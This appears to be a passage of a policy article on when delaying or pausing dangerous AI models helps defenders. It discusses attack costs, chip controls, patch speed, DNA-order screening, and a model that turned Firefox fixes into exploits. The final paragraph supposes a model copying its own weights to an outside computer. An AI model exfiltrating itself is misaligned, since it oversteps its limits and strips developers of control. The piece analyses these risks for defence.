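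A cloud company would also find it hard to spot an attacker by the size of the bill. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for two of Anthropic's Claude models. Smaller models keep improving too, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that those able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

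Governments also have less control over chips outside their territory. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, which may have widened the gap between American and Chinese models, but Chinese developers have still released open models only months behind the leading American ones.

### When delay helps

Delay is most useful when defenders can use the time to strengthen their systems. If officials keep a model with new hacking abilities off the market for two months, hospitals can use it under supervision to find and fix weaknesses in their software before criminals get a similar model. The delay achieves much less if the hospitals do not install the fixes.

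Security fixes can help attackers if they reach users slowly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. Faster updates would protect those users from someone with a copy of GLM-5.3, but halting a hosted model would not.

A few months may be too short to develop a vaccine against a biological weapon, but companies that make DNA to order could use the time to improve their checks on customers. A delay would also give officials time to try to persuade a developer not to publish a dangerous model's weights. Once copies have spread, an order to the publisher gains almost no time.

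Pausing an internal model can be worthwhile even if no outside defender knows about it, because the developer can repair the model's controls while the developer still has the only copy. The pause comes too late if the model has already copied its weights to a computer outside the company.
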